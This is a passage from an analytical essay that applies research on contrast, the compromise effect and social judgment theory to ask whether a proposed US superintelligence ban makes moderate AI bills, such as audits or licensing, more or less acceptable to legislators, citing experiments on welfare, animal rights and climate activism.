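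Anchoring tasks can produce contrast for a similar reason. In one of the three studies in Strack and Mussweiler's *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), judgements moved away from the anchor when people had to judge two sufficiently different things and their thoughts about the first did not apply to the second. A legislator might therefore see building superintelligence and filing an incident report late as such different offences that a long prison term for the first makes her want a lighter penalty for the second.

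### Are AI safety bills one category or several?

The inclusion/exclusion model implies that the Sanders–Casar bill could make policymakers less favorable to AI regulation in general and more favorable to the FRONTIER Act at the same time. A ban is an example of AI regulation, so a policymaker who dislikes the ban will probably think less of the whole category. The FRONTIER Act is a separate bill, and it may look reasonable next to a ban. Speaker Johnson was talking about the whole category when he said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

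Whether she considers the audits bill or AI regulation in general first could also matter. If she first judges the bill against the ban, a favourable view of it may carry over to AI regulation in general, as it did for the students who rated individuals first. If she starts with a poor opinion of AI regulation, the Mannheim results suggest that this opinion would carry over less to the bill. Students who had first given politicians in general lower ratings also rated the three individuals slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

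How much a legislator knows about the audits bill probably also matters. When people know little about someone, Bless and Schwarz argue, they fall back on what they think of the group. A disgraced colleague therefore hurts obscure politicians and helps well-known ones. Similarly, a legislator who knows the bill only as "another AI safety bill" would judge it by what she thinks of AI safety bills as a group. If she has read it and met its sponsors, she can judge it by its contents and compare it with the ban.

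People can easily lump the bills of 2026 together, partly because the words "AI safety" are attached to all of them and news articles list them one after another. Their sponsors make them easier to tell apart, since the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, while Sanders and Casar are both on the left. Licensing is more likely than audits to look extreme by association because the Sanders–Casar bill contains it. A House member who thinks of licensing as a clause of "the superintelligence ban" may find it more extreme than she would have found a separate licensing bill.

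The question a legislator asks about the bill could also matter. People who look for similarities between themselves and someone else tend to judge themselves as more similar to that person, while people who look for differences tend to judge themselves as less similar. A legislator who asks "Is this a step towards a ban?" will look for what audits and the ban have in common, whereas if she asks "How does this differ from the ban?" she will look for differences. On this account, opponents of audits would do well to ask the first question and supporters the second.

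That gives moderate groups a reason to distance themselves from radical ones. When the Alliance for Secure AI called for "a more measured approach", it gave lawmakers a reason to categorize its proposals separately. But distancing works against the door-in-the-face technique, so a moderate group probably can't benefit from both with the same policymaker.

Assimilation, in which a policymaker sees audits as similar to the ban, will make her think less of audits if she dislikes the ban, but may make her think better of them if she likes it. Contrast could make audits look feeble to someone who likes the ban. Few policymakers would enact a radical proposal, so the danger for moderates is mainly assimilation, though with policymakers who support the ban it could be contrast.

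Once a ban becomes part of the standard by which people judge proposals, it also affects how they see every proposal, not just audits. If it makes audits look mild, it should make incident reports and even voluntary pledges look mild too. A legislator who wants to do as little as possible doesn't become more likely to choose audits merely because everything short of a ban now seems moderate.

The effect should also shrink as a policymaker learns more. In the model, each new piece of information counts for less when a person already has a lot in mind. An election study that Bless and Schwarz cite found that earlier questions in a survey had less influence on political judgements as election day approached, presumably because voters had more information by then. By the same logic, one radical bill should matter most early in a debate, when the policymaker knows of few proposals.

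She may also realise that the ban is affecting her judgement and try to compensate. Bless and Schwarz give the example of someone who rates the weather in the American Midwest straight after rating Hawaii's. He is about to give the Midwest a 3, suspects that it looks bad only because of Hawaii, and gives it a 5 instead. Similarly, a House member who knows the popular version of the Overton window could suspect that someone proposed the ban to make audits look mild, and judge audits to be stricter than they first seemed.

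### When the moderate measure becomes the middle option

The *compromise effect* occurs when more people choose an option because it has become the middle one. It differs from contrast, which changes how strict a measure seems. A legislator could see audits as just as strict as before and still come to prefer them once they fall between doing nothing and a proposed ban.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to make imaginary purchases. Each product involved a trade-off between two features, such as calculators with more functions being more likely to need repair. The students saw different sets of calculators, so the same model was in the middle for some and at one end for others. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair received 26% of choices when it was at the end and 48% when it was in the middle. Across all products, being in the middle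 raised an option's share of choices by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases.

The extreme option made people more likely to choose its neighbour even when the extreme option was unavailable. Among students who saw only two apartments, one 11 miles away in very good condition and one 6 miles away in worse condition, half chose the nearer one. When the list also included a shabby apartment 1 mile away, marked as unavailable, 66% chose the apartment at 6 miles. Two kinds of calculator battery each gained 26 points in the same way. Hedgcock, Rao and Chen, in *Impact of Decoy Dynamics on Consumer Choice*, discuss a similar situation in politics, where voters consider three candidates and one drops out before election day. A ban with no chance of passing Congress could therefore still increase support for the option next to it.

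That option may be licensing rather than audits. When Simonson added a much more expensive or much cheaper television to a pair, more people chose the original television closer to the new one, and fewer chose the other. If a committee is choosing between incident reports and audits, a ban puts audits in the middle. But if it is choosing between audits and licensing, a ban puts licensing in the middle, and audits may lose support. In the range-frequency calculation, too, the ban helped licensing most.

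People may choose the middle option partly because it feels safe from criticism. Simonson asked another 100 students to predict how classmates would react to various choices. The students expected middle options to draw less criticism, but not to be any easier to justify. When asked which habit they would be more likely to criticise, 65 said avoiding the middle and 35 said choosing it. Some called people who always choose the middle "wishy washy".

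Legislators may be especially drawn to the middle because they have far more reason than students to worry about criticism, but Simonson found mixed evidence that such worry has this effect. He told some students that the class would evaluate their choices and promised others confidentiality. Expecting evaluation strengthened the compromise effect in a pilot study with 147 students, but not significantly in the main study.

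Kaisa Herne applied the idea to public policy in *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997). A *decoy* is an added option that reverses people's preference between two others. Herne studied two kinds. The first turns the policy it helps into a compromise, as a ban might do for audits. The second is clearly worse than the policy it helps but not clearly worse than that policy's rival. A ban fits this second description poorly, because its supporters consider it better than audits.

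Earlier experiments on decoys mostly used hypothetical choices, where people lost nothing by answering carelessly. Herne (1999) had people choose between gambles with real money at stake, and the decoys still shifted their choices.

A real bill is harder to identify as the middle option than a calculator described by two numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* raises this problem for decoys that are clearly worse than the favoured option, and counts only five studies that found an effect from such decoys when the choices were not highly stylised. The FRONTIER Act combines audits with a power to suspend development, so two legislators could disagree about whether it is the middle option. Once a bill reaches the floor, members vote yes or no rather than choosing from a list, so the compromise effect seems more likely to matter earlier, when party leaders and committees decide which bill to advance.

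### Does contrast change anything except the words?

The findings on contrast could all be correct and still not matter for whether policymakers accept moderate proposals. When a policymaker's strictness rating for audits drops from 5 to 4, as in the earlier example, she may have the same idea as before of what the auditors would do and what they would cost a company. She may have lowered the rating only to make room for a ban at the top of the scale. If so, she is no more likely to vote for the bill.

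The weight-lifting experiment is open to this objection because the students had to call the extra weight a 6. The range-frequency example is too, because its formula gives a judgement between 0 and 1 but not the value at which a legislator would vote yes. Parducci pointed out that people who invent their own rating categories follow the same principles as people who have to use fixed ones. That answers the charge that a particular rating scale creates the effect, but it is still evidence only about the words people choose.

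The wine experiment is harder to explain as a change in how people used the rating scale. Everyone saw the same lobster, cigarettes and TV guide, so if seeing them had merely stretched the scale, the ratings should not have depended on how people sorted the products. But sorting the wine with the lobster made people rate the wine more favourably than they did with no sorting. The sorting questions could still have changed which products people used to define the ends of the scale, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out that explanation.

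Simonson's and Herne's experiments avoid this problem by measuring choices, such as which calculator people pick or which gamble they take with real money at stake. A change in those choices can't be only a change in how people use a word. The experiments show that adding an extreme option can change what people choose. But they are evidence for the compromise effect, which can occur without any option seeming stricter or milder, so they don't show whether contrast can change choices.

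A direct test would include a question whose units mean the same thing whatever else policymakers have read, such as working hours. After reading about either a ban or an unrelated bill, they could estimate how many hours an audit would take, rate how strict audits are, and say whether they would vote for them. If the ban changed only the strictness rating, it would have affected only how they use the rating scale. If it also changed the estimated hours, it would have altered what they believe about audits. If it won audits more votes without changing the estimated hours, it would have made the same burden seem more acceptable.

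Even if a radical proposal changes only how people describe a moderate one, that could have some political value. A legislator who privately supports audits may stay silent because she expects her opponents to call them extreme. That accusation is harder to make when a ban is in the news, and Simonson's student participants did expect middle options to draw less criticism. The change in description would not persuade a legislator who thinks audits are a bad idea.

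## How far from a policymaker's own view can a proposal lie before it is rejected?

A new position on a social issue can either draw people towards it or entrench them in their existing views, as Muzafer Sherif and colleagues noted in their paper on weight-lifting. *Social judgment theory*, which Sherif and Carl Hovland developed in the 1950s and early 1960s, is meant to predict which will happen from the distance between the new position and the listener's own. Its evidence comes mainly from American students and concerns issues such as alcohol and elections, so applying it to lawmakers and AI is an inference.

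In this theory, listeners compare a proposal with their own view, so a legislator who contrasts the ban with hers will find the ban even more extreme. How she sees audits is a separate matter, because she may compare them with her own view, the ban, or both.

### Nine statements on four sheets

In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, Sherif describes how researchers measure the three latitudes. They write nine statements that run from one extreme on an issue to the other and print all nine on each of four sheets. The participant marks the statement she finds most acceptable on the first sheet and any others she accepts on the second. She then marks the statement she finds most objectionable on the third sheet and any others she finds objectionable on the fourth. The statements she never marks make up her latitude of non-commitment.

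An AI version could range from "The government should repeal all existing rules for AI developers" to "The government should permanently ban superintelligence", with audits and licensing in between. A legislator's four sheets would show which of these measures she could accept, while a single question about her favourite would show only that one.

Sherif's team used the method in the month before the 1956 presidential election, with 406 students at three universities in the American Southwest. The statements ranged from calling a Republican victory "absolutely essential" to saying the same of a Democratic victory. Students near either end typically rejected more statements than they accepted, and they rejected more than moderates did. Few people endorsed the most extreme statements, and campaign workers often chose the one next to the end.

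Knowing which other positions a person accepts or rejects also helps predict how she will change her mind. Roger Nebergall, in a chapter of *Foundations of Communications Theory* (Sereno and Mortensen, 1970), reports a study of political attitudes just before the 1960 election. Researchers noted whether each person accepted more positions on one side of her own view than on the other, and which position she found most objectionable. They used this to predict the direction of 342 changes and got 246 (72%) right, where guessing would get about half. Similarly, two legislators who both favour audits may be open to moving in opposite directions, one towards licensing and the other towards incident reports.

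### Wets and drys in Oklahoma

The theory's best-known test concerned prohibition in Oklahoma, where the sale of spirits was still illegal in the 1950s. Jackman and Sherif, in *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue*, count five failed attempts at repeal since 1907. For the test, published in 1957, Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Sherif recruited committed "drys", who supported prohibition, largely through temperance and religious groups. They also recruited far fewer committed "wets" and a large group of students not selected for their views. Participants marked their latitudes on nine statements and, in a later session, heard a speech that was strongly dry, strongly wet or moderately wet.

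People whose own view was close to the speaker's tended to think his view was even closer to theirs than it was, while people whose view was far from his tended to think it was even further away. The moderately wet speech shows this most clearly, because people on both sides heard it. Drys tended to hear it as wetter than it was, and wets tended to hear it as drier. Listeners also changed their opinions less often when their view was far from the speaker's.

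That speech is the part of the study most relevant to a moderate measure. A legislator who opposes nearly all AI regulation may hear a speech in favour of audits as support for something much stricter, even if nobody has proposed a ban. To measure the effect of proposing a ban, researchers would need to know how she saw audits beforehand.

*Communicator-Credibility and Communication-Discrepancy as Determinants of Opinion Change* (Choo, 1960) points out two weaknesses in the study. People with strong views on prohibition may have differed from people in the middle in other ways, so distance from the speaker's position may not explain why they resisted him. They also didn't know who the speaker was, so they could easily dismiss him as biased.

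### Caring more and rejecting more

Members of temperance groups held extreme views and cared a great deal about them. Social judgment theory attributes the wide range of positions they rejected, called their latitude of rejection, mainly to how much they cared, or their ego-involvement. If that is correct, someone who has made the issue part of her identity should reject more positions than someone who holds the same opinion but has not.

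In *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, Sherif, Kelly and colleagues compared two groups of ten Indian students at American universities. One group consisted of publicly committed nationalists, while students in the other thought well of India but took no part in Indian affairs. Each student sorted 50 statements about India, ranging from very favourable to very unfavourable, into as many piles as they liked, and could then label the piles acceptable or objectionable.

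| Average number of statements | Committed nationalists | Less involved students |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 16.0 | 21.9 |
| Rejected | 30.3 | 14.9 |
| Neither | 3.7 | 13.2 |

The nationalists rejected twice as many statements and were undecided about very few. The difference in how many they accepted was not statistically significant. The study had only 20 people, but it suggests that involvement mostly leads people to reject statements they would otherwise have no opinion on. That is bad for an advocate of licensing, because a legislator who has never thought about licensing is at least open to hearing about it.

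People can be highly involved without holding an extreme view. During a 1966 Senate campaign in Texas, many Democrats were undecided or lukewarm about the candidates. According to Sherif and her co-authors, the politically active ones rejected about as many positions as people with extreme views did, while the inactive ones left many positions unmarked. All legislators are politically active, so an undecided House member may have a wider latitude of rejection than an undecided voter. But if she is passionate about farm policy and indifferent to AI, her general involvement in politics might not matter much.

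McCroskey's *Latitude of Acceptance and the Semantic Differential* describes how much neutral answers can differ. One student took the neutral position on two topics. On one, the student accepted no other position and wrote in the margin, "I don't know anything about it." On the other, the student accepted every position and wrote, "I don't care one way or the other." A lawmaker with no declared view on AI licensing might know nothing about it, might not care, or might have thought about it for months and dislike every option.

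McCroskey also found a flaw in the nine-statement method. Someone at the end of the list can accept further statements only on one side, while someone in the middle can accept them on both, so people with extreme views will appear less tolerant even if they aren't. He asked 84 students about 12 topics and found that stronger attitudes went with slightly narrower latitudes of acceptance (correlations of about 0.3). When he left out the most extreme scores, the correlations fell to about 0.1 and were no longer significant. On legalised abortion, the number of statements students rejected also showed no clear trend across the less extreme positions. This undermines the claim that strong opinions by themselves narrow what people accept. It is weaker evidence against the claim about involvement, because the two groups of Indian students both favoured India and differed in how much they cared.

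### How far a speaker can go

Social judgment theory predicts that persuasion first rises and then falls as a speaker's position gets further from the listener's. If the speaker asks for almost exactly what the listener already wants, he has little room to change her mind. He can move her further by asking for somewhat more, but beyond some point she starts to see his position as more extreme than it is, becomes irritated and stops listening.

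Suppose, with invented figures, that a legislator prefers a strictness of 3 on the scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (a permanent ban). A speaker who argues for 5 might move her a quarter of the way there, to 3.5. One who argues for 7 might move her a fifth of the way, to 3.8. One who argues for a ban might move her only a twentieth of the way, to 3.35, a smaller shift than either of the others.

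In 1966 Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko tested the prediction by giving students an essay on how many hours of sleep people need a night. Most students already believed the answer was about eight, and the essays recommended anything from eight hours down to none. Some students read that the author was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, others that he was the director of a YMCA, a community organisation. The YMCA director changed opinions most when he recommended three hours, and had less influence when he went lower. The physiologist's influence kept growing until he recommended one hour.

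A more credible source could take a position further from the students' own before persuasion declined, though even the YMCA director could go surprisingly far. But few people regard sleeping eight hours as part of their identity, and on issues that they do, the theory predicts persuasion to peak at a smaller distance from a person's own view. The students also read a number before giving their own, so some of the shift may have been anchoring rather than persuasion.

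On this evidence, an eminent scientist could argue for a ban with less risk of a legislator rejecting it than an unknown activist could. But credibility depends on the listener. Choo divides it into expertise and trustworthiness, and a legislator may accept a scientist's expertise but doubt that he judges his own field fairly. Listeners who care more about an issue also seem to find fewer speakers credible. Sherif and colleagues had students rate the credibility of ten well-known politicians on several issues. Members of a conservative student group cared more than others about the loss of American gold reserves to foreign countries, and on that issue they typically found only three of the ten credible. Members of a left-wing group typically found four credible, and students in general found five.

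The conservatives also placed the politicians they distrusted further from their own position on gold, an average of 4.8 cm away on a nine-centimetre line, compared with 2.3 cm for the left-wing students. Similar shares of both groups held extreme views, so extremity alone does not easily explain the gap. If lawmakers behave the same way, a member who has built her career on AI will trust fewer of the people calling for a ban and see their demands as further from her own view.

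Other theories can also explain why credibility matters. Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, relied on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A listener who disagrees with a speaker can reduce this discomfort by moving towards the speaker's view or by deciding that the speaker doesn't know the subject, which is harder when the speaker is a Nobel laureate. The sleep experiment is therefore good evidence that credibility matters, but it can't show that latitudes are the reason.

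### Does persuasion really fall at long distances?

The research on distance and persuasion is contradictory, as Muzafer Sherif acknowledged in a lecture published as *On the Relevance of Social Psychology*. He cited a review that listed some experiments where people changed their views more the further the message was from their own, and others where the change dropped off at large distances. He said the results make sense once one considers how involving the topic was, who was speaking and how many answers people could choose from.

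Some of the evidence fits that reply. Choo describes an experiment with authoritative sources and factual topics, such as generating electricity from atomic power, in which messages further from people's own views changed those views more. In the Oklahoma study, where people cared about the issue and didn't know the speaker, more distant messages had less effect.

Researchers need to measure involvement in advance, because if they infer low involvement whenever attitude change doesn't fall at large distances, no result can count against social judgment theory. In *Models of Attitude Change in the Passive Communication Paradigm* (Cohen, 1971), participants watched or read messages in which five fictional people described one another. Participants moved a constant fraction of the way towards each message, however far away it was and whatever they thought of the person delivering it. This contradicts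 the theory's prediction that attitude change rises and then falls as distance grows. Yet Cohen observed that the theory could accommodate the result if one assumed that participants were not very involved, which is plausible because the people described were fictional.

In an experiment reported in *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, Bennett Tittler avoided this problem by first having other students rank topics by importance. He then gave 255 students with moderate views messages arguing for the other side. Two topics concerned sex roles, which students had ranked as important. The others were the merits of the German general Paul von Hindenburg and the prospects of an unknown comedian. Some students read irrelevant messages instead, which showed how many would have changed their answers anyway. Relevant messages raised the share who shifted towards the opposing view by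 22 to 25 percentage points on sex roles and by 45 to 50 points on the other topics. Involvement made people harder to persuade even though their views were moderate. But Tittler's messages were all moderately distant from the students' views, so his experiment does not show at what distance persuasion begins to fall.

Nor is it clear what happens inside the latitude of rejection. A listener may simply stay where she is, or she may move away from the speaker, which psychologists call a *boomerang effect*. Later researchers who turned the theory into equations have disagreed about this. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) describes a model with two thresholds, u for acceptance and t for rejection, where t is larger. If a is the listener's position and m is the message's, then:

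- she moves towards the message if |m − a| < u
- she does not move if |m − a| lies between u and t
- she moves away from the message if |m − a| > t

*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014), by contrast, interprets the theory as predicting that messages change listeners' views little when they are very close to those views or fall in the latitude of rejection, and most when they fall in between. The two-threshold model includes a zone in that middle range where messages don't change views at all.

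A radical proposal hurts moderates more if it repels a legislator than if it just fails to persuade her. If a legislator at 3 hears the case for a ban and moves to 2, her distance from audits at 4 doubles, whereas it stays the same if she doesn't move. *Is there negative social influence?* (2014) tested for this effect by showing people opinions that differed from theirs, in some cases from a person they had reason to dislike. It found no evidence that disagreement or dislike pushes people's opinions further away. About 58% of people did not change their opinion after the first exposure, and among the rest, larger disagreements tended to go with larger shifts towards the other person. A failed argument for a ban may therefore do less to push a legislator's own preferences away than the boomerang effect suggests, though politicians with a public record to defend could react differently.

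### Two legislators who both prefer 3

On a scale of strictness, incident reports are at 2, audits at 4, licensing at 6 and a permanent ban at 10. A senator and a representative both prefer a 3, so they would give a pollster the same answer if asked for their preferred policy. But the senator accepts anything from 2 to 5 and rejects anything above 7, while the representative accepts 2 to 4 and rejects anything above 5.

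Both reject the ban. Its effect on their views of the other measures depends on whether it makes those measures seem milder (contrast) or stricter (assimilation). In the table, the assumed shift is one point for contrast and one and a half points for assimilation. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Measure | Seems to be at | Senator | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban proposed | Audits | 4 | Accepts | Accepts |
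| No ban proposed | Licensing | 6 | Non-committal | Rejects |
| Ban proposed, contrast | Audits | 3 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Ban proposed, contrast | Licensing | 5 | Accepts | Non-committal |
| Ban proposed, assimilation | Audits | 5.5 | Non-committal | Rejects |
| Ban proposed, assimilation | Licensing | 7.5 | Rejects | Rejects |

If the proposed ban makes licensing seem more moderate (contrast), the senator, who previously had no view on licensing, accepts it. If the ban instead makes audits seem more radical (assimilation), the representative goes from accepting them to rejecting them. The same shift only makes the senator unsure about audits, because a proposal can lie further from her own view before she rejects it.

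This kind of contrast occurs with opinions as well as weights. Choo cites an experiment by the psychologist Walter Weiss in which people who had seen an extreme statement judged a speaker's position to be less extreme than they otherwise would have. This supports the idea that a radical proposal can make a moderate one seem less extreme, but it doesn't establish that anyone in the experiment then accepted the speaker's position.

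A shift in how extreme a measure seems changes a legislator's verdict only if it moves the measure across the boundary of what she accepts or rejects. If contrast had made licensing seem only half a point milder, the senator would have remained non-committal. Audits gain nothing from contrast in the table because both legislators already accepted them. A radical proposal can help most when a measure lies just outside what a legislator accepts, and hurt most when she is close to rejecting it.

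The example also assumes that the boundaries stay fixed while the measures move. If the ban only stretches the scale, so that the senator rates licensing a 5 without thinking any differently about it, she may also rate the limit of what she accepts a 4, which would still leave licensing outside it. The boundaries could also move by themselves. Suppose a fight over the ban turns AI into a test of party loyalty, and the representative becomes so involved that she rejects anything above 3.5. She would then reject audits at 4 even though she sees them as no stricter than before.

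### Rejecting the ban and rejecting audits

Social judgment theory predicts that both legislators will reject the ban, but that doesn't imply they will also reject audits. The latitude of rejection is only the set of positions a person objects to, and adding the ban to it doesn't add a neighbouring position such as audits. Before the ban was proposed, the representative accepted audits and would have objected to a ban if asked, and she can continue to hold both views.

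Committed opponents are the most likely to reject a moderate proposal along with a radical one. Sherif reports an experiment in which 300 students, about a third of them Black, sorted 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans by how favourable they were. When they could choose the number of piles, students with strong commitments needed only three or four, and they put a disproportionate share of the statements in the pile furthest from their own view. Sherif compares this to the partisan's attitude that anyone who isn't definitely for us is against us. The statements misplaced in that pile were mostly vague or middle-of-the-road, while people agreed much better on where the sharply worded ones belonged. That may be a reason for sponsors of an audits bill to spell out what auditors would do, since opponents can more easily group a vague promise of "oversight" with a ban.

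But these students grouped moderate statements with extreme ones without first hearing a new radical proposal. A committed opponent of AI regulation may likewise group audits with extreme measures before anyone has proposed a ban. If she later votes against both, we can't tell from her votes alone whether the proposed ban turned her against the audits bill or she never supported it.

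## What have experiments found about radical proposals and support for moderate ones?

Experiments can isolate the effect of a radical proposal by randomly choosing who sees it. If the people who saw it end up more favourable to a moderate proposal than people who didn't, the radical proposal is the likely cause. Researchers have run such experiments on welfare, immigration, animal rights and climate change, and most found that the radical side helps the moderate side a little. The results conflict on whether radical demands are enough to produce this effect or radical tactics are needed. The participants were members of the public and the experiments covered issues other than AI, so applying the results to Congress or to AI is an inference.

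### Open borders and a $15.10 minimum wage

In 2017, the political scientist Gabor Simonovits published six survey experiments on American policy issues, which are the closest test of the popular version of the Overton window. About 4,000 people took part, according to Reason's *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy*. All of them considered two moderate policies, one liberal and one conservative, and some also saw a more extreme policy.

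| Issue | Moderate policies | Extreme liberal policy | Extreme conservative policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Make it somewhat easier, or somewhat harder | Remove all limits | Ban it |
| Welfare | Increase it slightly, or reduce it slightly | Increase it radically | Abolish it |
| Abortion | Legal in most cases, or illegal in most cases | Always legal | Always illegal |
| Federal minimum wage | Raise it to $10.10, or keep it at $7.25 | Raise it to $15.10 | Cut it to $5.10 |

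Simonovits counted a policy as extreme if it was far from the positions of mainstream political actors at that time and place. The superintelligence ban was extreme by this definition in the Congress of September 2026.

A slight cut to welfare looked more centrist to people who had also read a proposal to abolish welfare, and a slight increase looked more centrist next to a radical increase. Reason reports the same pattern for every policy he tested.

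People who saw an extreme conservative policy were also more likely to prefer the moderate conservative policy to the moderate liberal one, and an extreme liberal policy had the opposite effect. Reason describes the effects as relatively small, and their size differed between samples. Simonovits recruited some participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and liberals were overrepresented there. He couldn't tell whether the participants' politics or their attentiveness explained the difference.

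Simonovits measured support only by which of the two moderate policies people ranked higher, regardless of where they ranked the extreme one. Someone who ranked open borders first could still count as preferring easier immigration to harder immigration. This measure fits Congress fairly well, since a member who would most like a ban may still have to choose between audits and nothing.

But most of his participants chose between moving policy in one direction or the other, while a legislator who dislikes the audits bill can leave the law unchanged. Of the issues in the table, only the minimum wage included the option of no change, because $7.25 was already the federal minimum.

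The minimum wage question also involved dollar amounts, so anchoring might explain some of the result there. But anchoring would have pulled people's preferred positions towards the extreme option, and Simonovits found no sign that those positions changed. If the undecided House member reacted the same way, a proposed ban could win her vote for audits without making her want stricter regulation.

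### How can someone change her choice without changing her view?

Suppose that she picks whichever option seems closest to her own view. On the 0-to-10 scale of strictness, her view is *x*, passing nothing is at 0, and audits seem to be at *a*. The halfway point between the two options is *a*/2, so she chooses audits if

*x* > *a*/2

If audits seem to be at 5, a legislator has to be above 2.5 to choose them. If a proposed ban makes audits seem to be at 4, she only has to be above 2. A legislator at 2.2 switches from nothing to audits. One at 1 still prefers nothing, and one at 6 already preferred audits.

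The halfway point between audits and nothing moves only half as far as audits do. The only people who switch are those whose views lie between the old halfway point and the new one, which may be why the effects on choices were small. For the same reason, Simonovits would not have expected any effect in a group where everyone held extreme views. How much proposing a ban could increase support for audits in Congress therefore depends on how many members are close to indifferent between audits and nothing.

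His results do not prove that people switched because the moderate policy looked milder. People may instead have switched because the extreme option put the moderate one in the middle, which is known as the compromise effect. The difference hardly matters to a group that wants audits to pass, but it matters more for predicting what happens when the extreme option disappears from the agenda, since the two effects might fade at different speeds.

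The survey also gave participants much less political context than members of Congress have. Participants read short policy statements with no famous sponsor and no campaign against them. A House member who hears about the superintelligence ban also hears that it comes from Bernie Sanders, and probably what her party leaders think of it.

Perceptions of candidates and parties also change. Waismel-Manor and Simonovits (2017), in *The Interdependence of Perceived Ideological Positions*, ran three experiments in Israeli surveys before the elections of 2009 and 2015, varying which candidates or parties people had to place on the political spectrum. Candidates and parties consistently looked more centrist when the list included a more extreme one on their side. The experiments measured only perceived positions, so they don't show that anyone became more willing to vote for them.

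### Separating the demand from the tactics

Experiments that present policies in a list don't test the effect of tactics, but in real movements radical demands and radical tactics usually go together. Simpson and colleagues separated demands from tactics in two experiments with 2,772 participants in total.

In each experiment, participants read about two groups in the same movement. The first group had either a moderate or a radical demand and used either moderate or radical tactics. Each participant saw one of these four combinations, chosen at random. The second group was moderate, and its description was always the same.

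The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The moderate group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, held peaceful demonstrations to draw attention to how farms treat animals. The experiment varied a second group's demands and tactics. This group wanted either better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, or a complete end to the human use of animal products. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and doused streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails, while some of its activists advocated violence against farmers.

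The climate experiment had 1,656 participants, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. They varied the agenda and tactics of one activist group. That group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its activists either marched and taught, or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

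Radical tactics by the other group improved opinions of the moderate group in both experiments.

| Rating of the moderate group | Animal rights (1 to 7): other group peaceful | Animal rights: other group radical | Climate (100-point scale): other group peaceful | Climate: other group radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seem | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.14 | 14.94 |
| How radical its demands seem | 2.17 | 2.01 | 23.15 | 19.05 |
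| Identification with the group | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.78 | 59.02 |
| Support for the group | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.31 | 73.15 |
| Willingness to act for it | Not measured | Not measured | 48.88 | 53.13 |

The gain in support for the moderate group was about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. At that size, a randomly chosen person who read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more strongly than a randomly chosen person who read about peaceful tactics about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

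In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group using them from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss four times as large as the moderate group's gain. An organisation concerned with its own standing would therefore be worse off using radical tactics, even if the movement as a whole were not.

Radical demands reduced support for the group that made them even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, but they did not clearly help the moderate group. Averaged across both kinds of tactics, support for the moderate group was about 5.1 out of 7 whether the other group's demand was moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, it was about 71 out of 100 either way. The P-values were 0.717 and 0.707, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 70% of the time. The radical demands also did not make the moderate group's demands seem significantly less radical. They raised identification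 with the moderate group from about 4.1 to 4.4 in the animal rights experiment, but the climate experiment didn't reproduce this.

### What about a radical demand made politely?

The most relevant comparison for the Sanders–Casar bill is between participants who read about a peaceful group with a moderate demand and those who read about a peaceful group with a radical one. For animal rights, support for the moderate group was 4.90 among those who read about the moderate demand and 5.12 among those who read about the radical one. For climate, the figures were 68.44 and 70.19.

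Both differences favour a helpful effect, but neither is large enough to rule out chance. A rough calculation from the published averages, assuming groups of equal size, gives 95% confidence intervals of −0.06 to 0.50 points for animal rights and −2.0 to 5.5 points for climate. Both intervals include zero, as well as effects as large as those that radical tactics produced. Simpson and colleagues found no reliable benefit from radical demands, but their data are consistent with a small one when the people making the demands avoid radical tactics.

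Support for the moderate group was highest when the other group combined a moderate demand with radical tactics, at 5.32 in the animal rights experiment and 73.52 in the climate experiment. An AI equivalent would be activists who chain themselves to a data centre but ask only for incident reports. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.42 points when the other group's demand was moderate, but by only 0.05 points when it was radical. The climate results leaned the same way. The difference was not statistically reliable in either experiment, so the pattern needs to be tested again before anyone bases a campaign on it.

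### Why would violence make a peaceful group more popular?

Simpson and colleagues propose that a group that organises petitions looks less radical next to people who throw stones. In their account, most people see themselves as reasonable, so they identify more with a group that looks reasonable, and identifying with it leads them to support it. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this explanation, but they measured identification without manipulating it, so some participants may have identified with the group because they already supported it.

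Participants may also have been guessing what other people thought. In the climate experiment, those who read about radical tactics believed that the moderate group had more public support, and this belief was correlated with their own support for the group. When the researchers controlled for this belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative. They interpret this as partial assimilation, in which the radical group's bad reputation somewhat harmed the moderate group's, but stronger positive effects masked the harm.

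Radical tactics increased support for the moderate groups by a similar amount among Republicans and Democrats, although Republicans supported those groups less overall. This is mildly encouraging for a bipartisan bill such as the FRONTIER Act, but a Republican senator has very different things at stake than a Republican survey participant.

The timing may have encouraged participants to contrast the two groups, since they learned about one only a few minutes after the other. Simpson and colleagues suspect that with a longer gap, people would be more likely to blend their impressions of the two. For example, a House member who reads about a blockade in June and meets a moderate group in September may remember only that AI safety activists caused trouble.

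### A more popular group with the same policies

Legislators vote on bills, and a bill does not necessarily become more popular when the group advocating it does. Simpson and colleagues also asked about the movements' wider goals. In the animal rights experiment, they asked people how likely they were to cut down on meat, and in the climate experiment they asked about environmental citizenship and climate policies.

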